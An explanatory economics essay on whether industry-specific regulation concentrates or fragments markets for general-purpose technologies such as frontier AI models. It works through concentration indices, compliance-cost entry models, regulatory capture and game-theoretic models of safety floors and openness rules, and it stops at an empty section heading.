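# Does sector-specific regulation fragment or entrench the providers of general-purpose technology?

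## General-purpose providers, sector rules and market concentration

A general-purpose technology is used in many industries, keeps improving, and yields most of its value only after its users invent ways to apply it. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. Most of the gains came when engineers put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor. The telephone network, cloud computing (renting computing power and storage over the internet) and artificial intelligence also fit this description.

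General providers supply the technology itself. Examples include an electric utility, AT&T when it ran most American telephones, a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, and an AI laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The laboratories sell access to foundation models, large AI models which learn from broad data and which customers can adapt to many uses. The most capable are called frontier models. A domain specialist sells to one industry, often by adapting a general provider's technology. Harvey, for example, sells AI software for contract review and other legal work. Economists call the provider upstream and the specialist downstream.

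A sector rule is a legal duty on the products, firms or activities of one industry. The US Food and Drug Administration must clear or approve many medical devices before a company may sell them, and American states reserve the practice of law to licensed lawyers. A horizontal rule applies across industries. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, covers both a hospital's patient files and a shoe shop's mailing list. Many sector rules are older than the AI products they now cover. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that sector rules should apply equally to AI and human services, so that financial advice meets similar standards whether a person or a model gives it. They accept that this may reduce the use of AI in some sectors.

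A general provider that sells to hospitals, banks and law firms must follow different rules for each. This could favour specialists, who need to know only one sector's rules. It could also favour the largest firms, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed and they can spread it over more sales. If the first effect is stronger, the rules fragment the market, dividing it among more firms, but if the second is stronger, they entrench the leaders, raising or protecting their market share or bargaining power.

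### Measuring concentration in two layers

Antitrust agencies usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a market of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, whose squared shares add up to a score of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of very many small firms scores close to zero. American agencies generally treat a score between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and anything higher as highly concentrated. The upper threshold was 2,500 until 2023, and some recent papers still use that figure. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so 2,600 corresponds to a little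 under four.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) depends on how the market is defined. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, officials reviewing a merger must define a "relevant market" before they calculate shares within it. A general-purpose technology always has at least two candidate markets. Suppose ten companies sell AI software to hospitals, each with a tenth of the sales. The downstream HHI is 10 × 10² = 1,000, at the bottom of the moderate range. If all ten run on models from two laboratories, each with half the business, the upstream HHI is 2 × 50² = 5,000.

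Suppose a regulator now requires approval of the underlying model, and only one laboratory seeks and gets it. The published standard also makes it easier for new software firms to enter the market, and the number of firms doubles to twenty. The downstream concentration index falls to 500, while the upstream index rises to 10,000. The rule has fragmented the market for hospital software and left a monopoly in the market for models, but an economist who studied only the software would conclude that competition had increased.

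So the question of whether sector rules fragment or entrench has no single answer. There are four outcomes to tell apart.

| Outcome | Upstream: the general technology | Downstream: products for one sector |
|---|---|---|
| General providers gain upstream | The leaders' shares grow | Many specialists may survive, all buying from the same few suppliers |
| General providers take over downstream | The leaders keep or extend their position | The providers' own products displace the specialists' |
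| Sector specialists become entrenched | Little change, since specialists can switch supplier | A few firms with approvals, licences or trusted names hold the market |
| Both layers divide | More providers, with smaller shares | More specialists, with smaller shares |

These can occur together. A sector might have three entrenched specialists that all depend on one laboratory, and the HHI would not show whether the specialists or the laboratory keeps the profit.

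The laboratories can take over a downstream market without a regulator's help. No licensing board controls who may write software, and annual spending on the laboratories' own coding products rose from $1 billion in 2025 to $24 billion in 2026, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Spending on other firms' coding products grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion, so the laboratories' share rose from roughly 23 percent to 71 percent. If the laboratories gained share much more slowly in a regulated sector, that would be some evidence that its rules protect specialists, though medicine and law differ from coding in many other ways.

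### The natural-monopoly argument of 2023

Frontier AI was concentrated before sector rules had much effect on it. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, puts the HHI of the language-model market at 4,558 in the first quarter of 2023, when OpenAI held 65 percent of the market. In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek attributed the concentration to the structure of costs.

An AI laboratory pays for computing power, data and scarce engineers before it makes its first sale. Estimates of this upfront cost for OpenAI's GPT-4 ran to more than $100 million. Answering one more query then costs very little. If training costs F and each query costs c, a firm that answers Q queries spends F + cQ in total, or F/Q + c per query. This average falls as Q grows, so the largest firm can undercut the others. Two firms that split the same queries spend 2F + cQ, which is F more than one firm would. Economists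 call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek remark that, on cost alone, a single producer of frontier models would be efficient.

The effect is stronger because one model, with minor changes, can plan a holiday or find errors in code, so a laboratory can recover F from many industries. Early entrants had also secured inputs that latecomers would struggle to get. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, for example, it gained the exclusive right to provide the company's cloud computing. Vipra and Korinek therefore predicted one or a few producers at the frontier and intense competition behind it.

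They worried that the leaders would then extend their power into downstream markets. But they also saw an obstacle that matters in sectors such as medicine. Healthcare providers hold the records needed to adapt a model to clinical work. A hospital can use its own records, but an AI laboratory that wanted to offer care itself would have to acquire such records.

Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described a different market in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4 and found prices so low that the leaders barely covered their variable costs. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. Korinek and Vipra kept their earlier argument about costs, but now described concentration as something those costs might cause later.

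In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the argument that high fixed costs make AI a natural monopoly. A fixed cost excludes rivals only if it is large compared with demand. They describe a hypothetical market in which $1 billion of training and $5 billion of serving costs bring in over $10 billion of revenue. A second firm that trained a duplicate model would raise the industry's costs by a sixth. This would be wasteful but hardly prohibitive, and customers might gladly pay the extra cost for a somewhat different product.

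Their other objection is that, if training costs keep falling at the recent rate, a laboratory that spends heavily to reach the frontier will have only a short time there before cheaper imitators catch up. They cite a March 2024 estimate that the cost of training a model of given ability halves every eight months, an eightfold fall in two years. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million, excluding earlier research, to train its V3 model in late 2024, and V3 was far better than GPT-4.

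### The frontier market in late 2026

The cheap rivals did arrive, and most are open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the leading open models' scores on 3 December 2026 and identifies when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each one. This was 93 days earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days earlier for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Flagship open models released since 2024 have mostly trailed by two to six months at release, with no steady trend. Laboratories may have had better models in private, so the true lag could be longer. Similarly, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open.

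Spending, by contrast, became much more concentrated between 2025 and 2026 by Menlo Ventures' estimates, although an open alternative was never far behind. In 2026, Anthropic took 55 percent of what businesses spent on direct access to language models, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. Squaring and adding those shares gives an HHI of at least 4,067. The 2025 shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent, which give at least 2,770. These estimates should be treated with some caution because Menlo has a stake in Anthropic and relied on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. But moving ten points from Anthropic to Google would still leave the 2026 index above 3,300.

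Price accounts for much of the difference. In the same survey, open models' share of American businesses' usage rose from 11 to 19 percent in the year to September 2026, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*). A million tokens (the pieces of text that laboratories bill by) cost $0.13 on average from an open model and about $0.70 from a closed one. At those prices, 19 percent of usage comes to about 4 percent of spending.

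Measures that ignore price make the market look far less concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an HHI of 1,149 from July 2026 usage on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models. No provider had as much as a fifth of that usage. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships regardless of size. Its result converts to an HHI of only about 360, though its authors expect revenue shares to show more concentration. Du's series had fallen to 2,086 by early 2026, which Du calls moderate under the old threshold but which is high under the current one.

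Developers presumably use OpenRouter to shop around, so its figures probably overstate how readily a typical company switches providers. Usage is still a better guide than spending to whether a bank could find another supplier, though spending better indicates which firms can pay for audits, compliance staff and lobbyists. An average over all uses can also hide concentration in the sectors that matter most here. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, finds that a small number of commercial providers dominate legal and health-related tasks, as they do programming and translation.

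The market is concentrated, but its leaders can still change. Google lost more than half of its share of spending in a year, and Anthropic, which Vipra and Korinek introduced in 2023 as "another player", now leads. Menlo's explanation is that spending follows capability. This is consistent with a warning Akimitsu repeats from the antitrust literature, that a high HHI may mean only that better firms have won customers. A natural monopoly like a railway should be harder to displace. The number of leading firms has stayed small since 2023, and the cost of becoming one remains a plausible reason.

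### Separating the effect of rules from other causes

This makes it hard to tell how regulation has affected market concentration. If two laboratories supply most of the AI in a country's hospitals, medical rules may be the cause, or the hospitals may have bought what everyone else was buying. To tell which, researchers have to estimate how the market would have looked without the rules, and how they do so depends on the kind of evidence they use.

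Economic models isolate the effect of a rule by assumption. The modeller fixes the costs of entry and compliance, adds the rule, and works out which firms stay in the market. This shows the direction of the effect and the conditions that would reverse it, but not its size in any actual industry. The histories of electricity and telephony involve real general-purpose providers over many decades, long enough for legislators to write rules, for companies to use them to their advantage and for later governments to undo them. But it is difficult to isolate what any one rule did, because there are only two such histories and technology and demand kept changing throughout.

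Estimates of the size of regulation's effects come from before-and-after studies, which compare firms that a new law covers with similar firms outside its reach over the same months and attribute the difference to the law. The best of these studies are about websites, medical device makers and banks, so applying their results to a frontier laboratory requires arguing that the cases are alike. Cloud computing and the AI products now sold to doctors, lenders and lawyers are much closer to the question, but they lack a comparison group because several rules often bind the whole sector at once and many of the products are only a year or two old. The nearest thing to a comparison group is coding, which has $34 billion of spending and no regulator of its own.

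## What theory says about fixed compliance costs

A compliance cost can reduce the number of firms in a market even if every firm pays the same amount. The standard model of this has n identical firms, each deciding how much to sell. The price is a number a minus the total quantity sold, and each unit costs c to make. In equilibrium each firm sells (a − c)/(n + 1) units and earns a margin of (a − c)/(n + 1) on each one. After a fixed cost F, its profit is

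(a − c)²/(n + 1)² − F

Firms enter as long as they expect to cover the fixed cost F. Let a − c = 12 and F = 4. Five firms earn 144/36 = 4 each, just enough to cover F. A sixth would cut each firm's earnings to 144/49, or about 2.9, so it stays out. If a regulator then requires each firm to spend 5 on compliance, whatever its sales, F rises to 9 and the market supports only three firms, each earning 144/16 = 9. The HHI rises from 2,000 to 3,333, and the margin on each unit rises from 2 to 3.

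The three remaining firms gain nothing from this, because compliance uses up all their extra earnings. A slightly cheaper rule would leave them better off. If compliance costs 4, F is 8, which a fourth firm still cannot cover, so the three firms make a profit of 1 each, whereas the original five made none. A firm that expects to survive could therefore favour a rule even though it has to pay to comply.

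Existing firms have a further advantage if they cannot recover what they spent on entry. Suppose all five had already spent the original 4 when the rule took effect. Four of them could stay, since each would earn 5.76 and compliance would cost 5. A newcomer would have to earn at least 9 to cover both entry and compliance.

The size of the market matters as much as the size of the cost. If a − c doubles to 24, the market supports seven firms even with the rule. Goldstein and Salib compare fixed costs with demand in the same way when they discuss the cost of training models. A rule that leaves room for only one or two firms selling software for a rare disease may have little effect on the market for general-practice software.

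### A generalist and a specialist under one rule

The entry model assumes identical firms, so it cannot predict whether general providers or domain specialists would survive. *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) models a market with one firm of each kind. It concerns privacy law, a horizontal rule, and its examples include Google News competing with a celebrity gossip site and a Visa card competing with a department store's own card.

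A customer's needs add up to 1. The generalist serves all of them at quality q_L. The specialist serves only a share s, its niche, but at a higher quality q_H. A customer who uses both firms gets s·q_H + (1 − s)·q_L. Each firm's revenue is proportional to the share of needs it serves, at rate p_T if it uses customer data (to target advertising, for example) and a lower rate p_U if it does not.

The privacy rule requires a firm to get consent before it uses a customer's data. Giving consent takes time and is annoying, and this burden, d, is the same whether the firm serves one of the customer's needs or all of them. The specialist first decides whether to enter at a cost F. If it enters, both firms choose at the same time whether to use data. The customer then picks one firm or both.

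Without the rule both firms use data, the customer uses both, and the specialist enters if s·p_T is greater than F. With the rule, the customer weighs d against what each firm adds. The generalist would serve the niche anyway, at lower quality, so the specialist adds only s(q_H − q_L). If that is less than d, the customer will not consent, and the specialist has to manage without data. The rule therefore keeps out a specialist that would otherwise have entered when

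s(q_H − q_L) < d and F/p_T < s < F/p_U

In a numerical example, the niche is 0.2, the generalist's quality is 1 and the specialist's is 1.5, revenue rates are 10 with data and 4 without, the consent cost is 0.3, and the entry cost is 1.5. The specialist's better quality is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the customer, which is less than the consent cost. Consenting to the generalist is still worthwhile, because a customer who dropped it would lose 0.8.

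| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist's revenue if it enters | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |
| Specialist's entry cost | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Specialist's decision | Enters | Stays out |
| Generalist's revenue | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Customer's payoff | 1.1 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |

The generalist's revenue rises by a quarter. The customer loses 0.1 in quality and 0.3 in the trouble of consenting. The model includes no value for privacy itself, so these figures are not a full account of whether the rule is worthwhile.

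With these numbers, the rule excludes specialists whose niche is between 0.15 and 0.375. Specialists with smaller niches would not have entered anyway, and those with larger niches can survive without data. A specialist with a niche of 0.2 would need a quality above 2.5 to win consent, which is more than two and a half times the generalist's quality.

The advantage can also go to the specialist. Suppose the specialist covers 0.8 of the customer's needs at a quality of 2. The customer now gains 0.8 by adding the specialist and only 0.2 by adding the generalist, so with a consent cost of 0.3 the generalist has to do without data. This case may better describe a radiologist or a tax lawyer, whose working needs fall mostly within one field. The case in which the rule favours the generalist better fits a consumer with many small needs.

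Campbell and colleagues find that a specialist survives in more cases, though not all, if it can cut its price to make up for the trouble of consent. They expect the harm to competition to be greatest where the product is free, as on ad-funded websites. Researchers were able to test this on websites after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. Most firms that sell AI to hospitals and banks charge for it, so they have more room to cut prices. Regulators can also reduce the trouble of consent directly, for example with a standard consent form that customers learn to recognise.

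### Several rules with shared work

In the privacy model, one consent covers everything a general provider does. Under separate sector rules, the provider's breadth helps it only if compliance work for one rule also counts towards the others.

Suppose compliance in each of three sectors costs 10, and 60 percent of the work is common to all three. The common part might be security testing and record-keeping. A generalist does it once, for 6, and then pays 4 in each sector, a total of 18. Three specialists, one in each sector, pay 10 each, or 30 together. With k sectors, a cost of C in each and a shared fraction σ, the generalist saves

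σ(k − 1)C

which here is 0.6 × 2 × 10 = 12. If the sectors share no work, σ is zero, both sides pay 30 and the advantage vanishes. The generalist could even pay more than the specialists if the rules conflict, for instance if one regulator wants it to keep records that another wants it to delete.

The gap is wider for a firm deciding whether to enter one more sector. A generalist that already complies in medicine and finance pays 4 to add law, while a new legal specialist pays 10. If the next entrant to the legal market would earn 7, only the generalist will enter. This advantage shrinks if the specialist can buy the common work from a supplier such as a cloud company, though it then has to bargain with that supplier.

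Pillai and Kim use a similar comparison in *General Purpose Technologies, Specialization, and Output Growth* to explain why independent suppliers of general technology exist. They divide a common supplier's research cost by what its customers would spend in total if each did the research alone. If this ratio falls as customers are added, the customers do better in the long run by leaving the research to the supplier. In the compliance example, the ratio is 1 for one sector, 0.7 for two and 0.6 for three, but it stays at 1 if no work is shared.

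Their examples include machine tools. Nineteenth-century American makers of firearms, bicycles and sewing machines all needed to bore, mill and grind metal. Mechanics in workshops attached to large factories found that an improvement made for one industry also worked in another, and some of these workshops became independent toolmakers. Whether medical, financial and legal rules have as much in common as gun and bicycle manufacturing did is an empirical question, and the answer could differ for each pair of sectors.

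### When general suppliers displace specialised ones

A technology made for every market lets them share work, but it usually fits each one less well than a technology made for that market alone. Bresnahan and Gambardella (1998), in *The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market*, relate this trade-off to how demand is spread. Demand is "broad" when it comes from many markets of similar size and "deep" when a few large markets account for most of it. Broad demand favours general suppliers, while deep demand favours dedicated technology because each large market can pay for its own.

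In a made-up example, a dedicated technology costs 10 to develop for each market, while a general one costs 30 in total but loses a tenth of the value in every market because it fits less well. If there are ten markets worth 20 each, the general technology yields 180 − 30 = 150 and the dedicated ones yield 200 − 100 = 100. If the same demand comes from two markets worth 100 each, the general technology still yields 150, but the dedicated ones yield 200 − 20 = 180.

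Sector rules can change either side of this calculation. They favour the general supplier when they add a fixed cost to every dedicated technology, but they make the general technology fit less well when they require features specific to one sector. In the ten-market case, if the loss from poor fit rises from 10 to 40 percent, the general technology yields only 90, less than the dedicated ones.

Conti, Gambardella and Novelli (2019), in *Specializing in Generality*, tested a version of the theory on American laser companies. Some of these companies make lasers and sell them to other manufacturers, while others build finished systems, such as surgical equipment. Between 1994 and 1999, six states introduced sector-specific safety rules that required makers of finished systems to register, pay fees, report injuries and accept inspections. The rules added little or nothing to the cost of making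 the laser itself. Conti and colleagues followed 204 firms from 1993 to 2001 and compared those in the six states with those elsewhere.

After a state introduced its rules, the number of companies selling finished systems there fell by about 15 percent. Laser suppliers that had no finished products of their own became more likely to stay upstream and widen the uses of their lasers. The probability that such a firm did both in a given year rose from 14 to 25 percent, though this was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Across all firms, the increase was only about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

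The results for broad and deep demand are also in the direction Bresnahan and Gambardella's theory predicts. The probability rose by 13 points for firms whose potential customers were spread widely across markets and fell by 8.5 points for firms whose customers were more concentrated. But the two groups scored 0.735 and 0.711 on the study's measure of breadth, a very small difference to explain such a large gap in outcomes.

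The rule on finished products therefore reduced the number of downstream firms and probably encouraged some suppliers to become more general. It did not push suppliers into the downstream market, because it made that market more expensive to enter. However, most of the laser companies were small or medium-sized, and a frontier laboratory could afford downstream compliance costs that would have deterred those companies.

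### Firms that seek regulation

In all these models, firms react to a rule imposed from outside. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, which is now called regulatory capture. A rule that keeps out competitors brings a large gain to each of a few firms and costs each customer only a little, so the firms have much more reason than the customers to organise and lobby. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline since it was created in 1938.

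Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), explained why a leading firm might want a rule that is expensive for everyone. The leader gains if the rule raises the price it can charge for its current output by more than the rule raises the leader's average cost. If compliance costs every firm $1 million a year, a leader that sells a million units pays $1 per unit, and a rival that sells 100,000 pays $10. If the small firms have to raise their prices by $10 to stay in business, the leader can do the same and keep up to $9 more on each unit. The leader can gain even if no rival closes, and it never has to sell at a loss, which it would have to do in a price war.

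Critics of AI regulation often make this argument about AI laboratories. *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent*, an article from the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, cites OpenAI's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which the company's leadership supported licences for AI. It compares this with large cryptocurrency exchanges that built compliance departments and then lobbied for federal licensing. In its example, a $2 million compliance bill equals 0.2 percent of revenue for a billion-dollar company and 20 percent for a $10 million start-up.

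One reply to this criticism is that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked senators to consider licensing or testing only for models above a threshold of capability, which would have spared most start-ups. This is a fair answer for small software firms but a weaker one for a laboratory close to the frontier, because the firms most likely to take OpenAI's customers are those about to cross the threshold.

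Another reply is that the large companies oppose some costly rules. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill with safety duties for developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their opposition suggests that they don't simply want expensive regulation, but it also fits Salop and Scheffman's theory, because the bill put its costs on the largest developers and spared smaller ones. Lobbying shows which firms expect a particular rule to hurt them, but it is poor evidence that AI companies want regulation in general.

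A company can also profit from a rule it believes is necessary. The R Street Institute accepts this and describes lobbying for such rules as ordinary business strategy. Its argument that regulation creates monopolies therefore depends on whether compliance costs small firms much more in proportion to their size.

### Compliance costs by firm size

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated how much of each firm's wage bill went on regulatory work across the American economy. They scored 19,636 descriptions of work tasks from a government database by how closely each related to regulation, which gave them a score for every occupation, from compliance officers to nurse practitioners. They then used these scores and a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to make their estimates.

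The average firm spent between 1.3 and 3.3 percent of its wage bill on compliance work, depending on how broadly one defines it. The measure seems to track real changes in regulation. For example, it rose among credit card issuers after a 2009 law limited their fees and fell in oil and gas extraction after Congress relaxed environmental rules in 2005.

Compliance spending as a share of wages rose with the number of employees up to about 500 and then declined. The share at firms of around 500 employees was about 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest, which implies that the largest firms' share was about 25 percent higher than the smallest firms'. The pattern was clear in finance and retail and weaker in manufacturing and utilities.

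Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to rules that exempt small firms or set lighter requirements for them. They attribute the later decline to fixed costs, since large firms can assign compliance to specialists instead of spreading it among other staff. They found no sign that inspectors treated small firms more leniently.

This is strong evidence against the idea that regulation in general burdens the smallest firms most. Differences of 18 or 47 percent are also far smaller than the hundredfold difference in R Street's illustration, which assumes that the start-up and the billion-dollar company pay the same amount to comply. But the figures combine all the rules a firm faces, and a single rule without exemptions could still have the effect R Street describes.

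The measure also covers only the wages paid by firms already in business. It leaves out the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which is the cost that matters most in the entry model, and it cannot count the firms that were deterred from starting by those costs. It also omits payments to outside lawyers and consultants, though these are under 10 percent of compliance costs in finance and manufacturing, according to industry surveys. The study is therefore a better guide to which existing firms carry the heaviest burden than to how many potential competitors a rule keeps out.

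The middle of the curve is the main concern for domain specialists, because a company there has outgrown the exemptions but cannot yet spread its costs like a large firm. It is near the peak of the curve at the stage when it might start to challenge a general provider.

### Exemptions for small firms

Regulators can exempt firms that are too small to bear a fixed compliance cost, but the exemption can discourage those firms from growing. In the entry model, fully exempting new firms would lower their fixed cost from 9 back to 4. Suppose, however, that a rule costs $500,000 a year and applies to firms with sales above $10 million. A firm that keeps 20 percent of its sales as profit before paying that cost makes $2 million at the threshold. Above the threshold, it needs sales of $12.5 million to make the same profit, so it has little reason to expand unless it expects sales to exceed $12.5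 million.

Firms respond to size thresholds in regulation. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that an unusually large number of French firms stay just below that size. An exemption for small firms can therefore increase their number while protecting the largest firms from competitors that might otherwise have grown. These effects are weaker when a cost rises gradually with sales than when it applies in full at a threshold.

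Some AI laws also make allowances for company size. The European Union's AI Act lets small companies file simpler technical documents for high-risk systems and sets lower limits on their fines. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies some duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is probably a better threshold than headcount for AI companies, because they can reach very large sales with few employees.

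Exempting small firms is harder to justify when a sector rule exists to keep dangerous products off the market, because a faulty diagnostic program can harm a patient whatever the size of its maker. A regulator can charge a small firm lower fees or give it free advice, but it cannot easily excuse the firm from showing that its program works. If producing that evidence accounts for most of the fixed cost, the firm still bears most of that cost.

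## What theory says about rules on a supply chain

A company that must show its diagnostic program works has less control over how well it works if the program runs on another firm's model. Some of the program's errors come from the model, and the laboratory that trained it decides how much to test and correct it before selling access. The economic models of compliance costs leave this out because each firm in them makes its own product. When a specialist buys from a general provider, a rule on one firm changes what the other does and can change how they divide the revenue.

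### A game with safety floors

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe this relationship as a game with four steps:

1. A regulator announces minimum safety levels, or floors, for the provider, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The provider builds the general technology and brings it to some level of safety.
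4. The specialist adapts the technology to one use and can make it safer still.

Either firm can withdraw, in which case neither earns anything. Penalties are high enough that a firm that stays always meets its floor.

In the simplest version, revenue depends only on safety. The provider brings safety to β₀ and the specialist raises it to β₁. Customers pay r for each unit of safety in the finished product, and the provider receives a share δ of that revenue. The profits are

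Provider: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

where c₀ and c₁ are cost coefficients. Because costs rise with the square of the improvement, each further unit of safety is more expensive than the last.

Suppose customers pay 2 per unit of safety, the firms have fixed an equal split, and both cost coefficients are 1. Each firm then receives 1 per unit. The specialist improves the product until further improvement would cost more than it brings in, which happens after 0.5 units. It adds those 0.5 units regardless of what the provider does, so the provider makes the same calculation and also invests 0.5. Safety reaches 1.0, and each firm earns 1.0 − 0.5² = 0.75.

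Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.9, which is below the 1.0 the market already delivers. If the provider invests nothing, the specialist will bring the product up to 0.9 by itself, at a cost of 0.9² = 0.81. It receives 0.90 and keeps 0.09, which is better than withdrawing. The provider receives 0.90 and spends nothing. Returning to its old investment would cost it 0.25 and bring in only 0.10 more. Safety therefore falls to 0.9, and the specialist loses most of its profit.

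The same formulas give the results of other floors:

| Rule | Provider's investment | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 on the specialist | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 on the specialist | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 on the provider | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 on the provider and 1.2 on the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

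Laufer and colleagues call the fall in safety "backfiring". They prove that, with costs of this form, there is always some floor on the specialist alone that causes it, as long as each firm gets a share of the revenue. In this example, floors between 0.75 and 1.0 backfire, and the provider ignores lower ones. A stricter floor of 1.2 makes the product safer, but the provider invests only enough to stop the specialist from withdrawing and takes all the profit. A floor on the provider alone shifts profit toward the specialist.

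If the provider must also meet a floor of 0.5, the specialist's floor of 0.9 no longer backfires, because the provider can't cut its investment. Safety returns to 1.0 and each firm's profit to 0.75. With floors of 0.6 for the provider and 1.2 for the specialist, both firms earn more than they would without any rule. Without a rule, both invest too little because each pays the full cost of its own improvements but receives only half of the revenue from them. They could promise each other to invest more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. The floors make the promises enforceable. A laboratory might therefore ask for regulation even if it had no rivals whose costs it wanted to raise.

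### Revenue shares, mergers and other sectors

The worked case uses an equal split, but a rule can also change the split. In one of the paper's examples, customers pay 1 per unit of safety and the firms choose the share that maximises their combined profit. Without a rule, safety is 0.5 and the provider gets half of the revenue. A floor of 0.49 on the specialist raises the provider's share to 88 percent and leaves the specialist with no profit.

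Laufer and colleagues do not study mergers, but their formulas can also be used to work out when the provider would gain by taking over the specialist's work. A single firm with the same costs would keep all the revenue from its improvements, so in the worked case it would raise safety to 2 and earn 2, while the two separate firms earn a combined 1.5. The floor of 0.9 on the specialist reduces the separate firms' combined earnings to 0.99, which increases the gain from merging from 0.5 to 1.01. Floors of 1 on the provider and 2 on the specialist would eliminate the gain. A weak rule on specialists could therefore encourage general providers to take over specialist work, though a laboratory without clinical records might not match a medical specialist's costs.

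A rule in one sector can also affect another. Suppose the provider sells the same base technology to specialists in two sectors, on the same terms as before. One investment now earns revenue in both sectors, so without a rule the provider invests 1 and safety is 1.5 in each. If a regulator sets a safety floor of 1.4 in the first sector, the provider does best by halving its investment. Safety falls to 1.4 in the regulated sector and further, to 1.0, in the unregulated one.

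Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of the game in which the firms could invest in performance as well as safety. Weak floors that fell mainly on the specialist still made products less safe. Most of the floors that left both firms better off divided the burden about equally.

All these results depend on the specialist having only one provider to choose from. A specialist left with 0.09 would want to switch to a rival provider whose model already had 0.5 units of safety, because it would earn 0.75 at the same revenue share. The rival would also earn 0.75, so it would have good reason to make the offer. Open-weight models could serve as the alternative, but only if someone has done the safety work on them.

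The game also leaves out the entry of new firms, so it cannot show whether fixed compliance costs, which reduced the number of firms in the simpler models, would leave the provider with fewer specialists to sell to. It leaves out liability too. If an injured patient could sue the laboratory as well as the software company, the laboratory would have a reason to invest in safety even without a floor.

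### Rules that favour open models

A regulator can strengthen specialists more directly by encouraging providers to make their models easier to obtain and adapt. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines this with one provider and one specialist. The provider has a model with performance α₀ and chooses how open to make it, ω. A value near 0 means that customers can only send queries to the provider's servers, and 1 means that anyone can download every component and use it freely. The specialist then raises the model's performance to α₁.

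The regulator sets an openness threshold, θ, and a penalty, p, for releasing a model below it. The penalty can be a fine or the cost of paperwork from which open models are exempt. The EU AI Act, for example, excuses some open models from documentation duties, but not if their developers charge for them. The profits are

Provider: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

Specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

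where the provider pays p only if ω is below θ. Here ε measures the benefit to its reputation from openness, δ is its negotiated share of revenue from a closed model, and c is the cost of running the model. Openness costs the provider licence revenue and the expense of preparing the model for release. It makes adaptation cheaper for the specialist, who must however pay more of the running costs.

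The provider opens its model to the required level only if the penalty is greater than

θ[α₀ + (δ − ε − c)α₁]

Suppose α₀ is 1, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1, c is 0.01, and the specialist's improvements are small enough to ignore. A closed model earns the provider 0.49 before any penalty. With a threshold of 0.2, the provider complies if the penalty is above 0.278. If the regulator doubled the threshold to 0.4, an open model would lose money, so the provider would keep its model closed and pay any penalty below 0.49. It would withdraw the model if the penalty were higher.

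Qiu and colleagues find three possible outcomes. When the penalty is too low relative to the threshold, the model stays closed and both firms lose, because the provider pays the penalty and negotiates a larger share of the revenue to make up for it. When the penalty is high enough and the original model is weak, both firms can gain, because the specialist's improvements add more revenue than the provider gives up. When the original model is strong, openness helps the specialist at the provider's expense.

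Frontier models are strong, so a rule that made laboratories open them would probably transfer profit to specialists. But enforcing the rule would also take a larger penalty, because the provider of a strong model has more revenue to lose. The economic model leaves out the risks of releasing a dangerous model, and it leaves out rival providers, which might open their models to win customers even without a rule. It also has only one specialist, so it cannot show how many new firms cheaper access would attract.

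### Competition between specialists and computing subsidies

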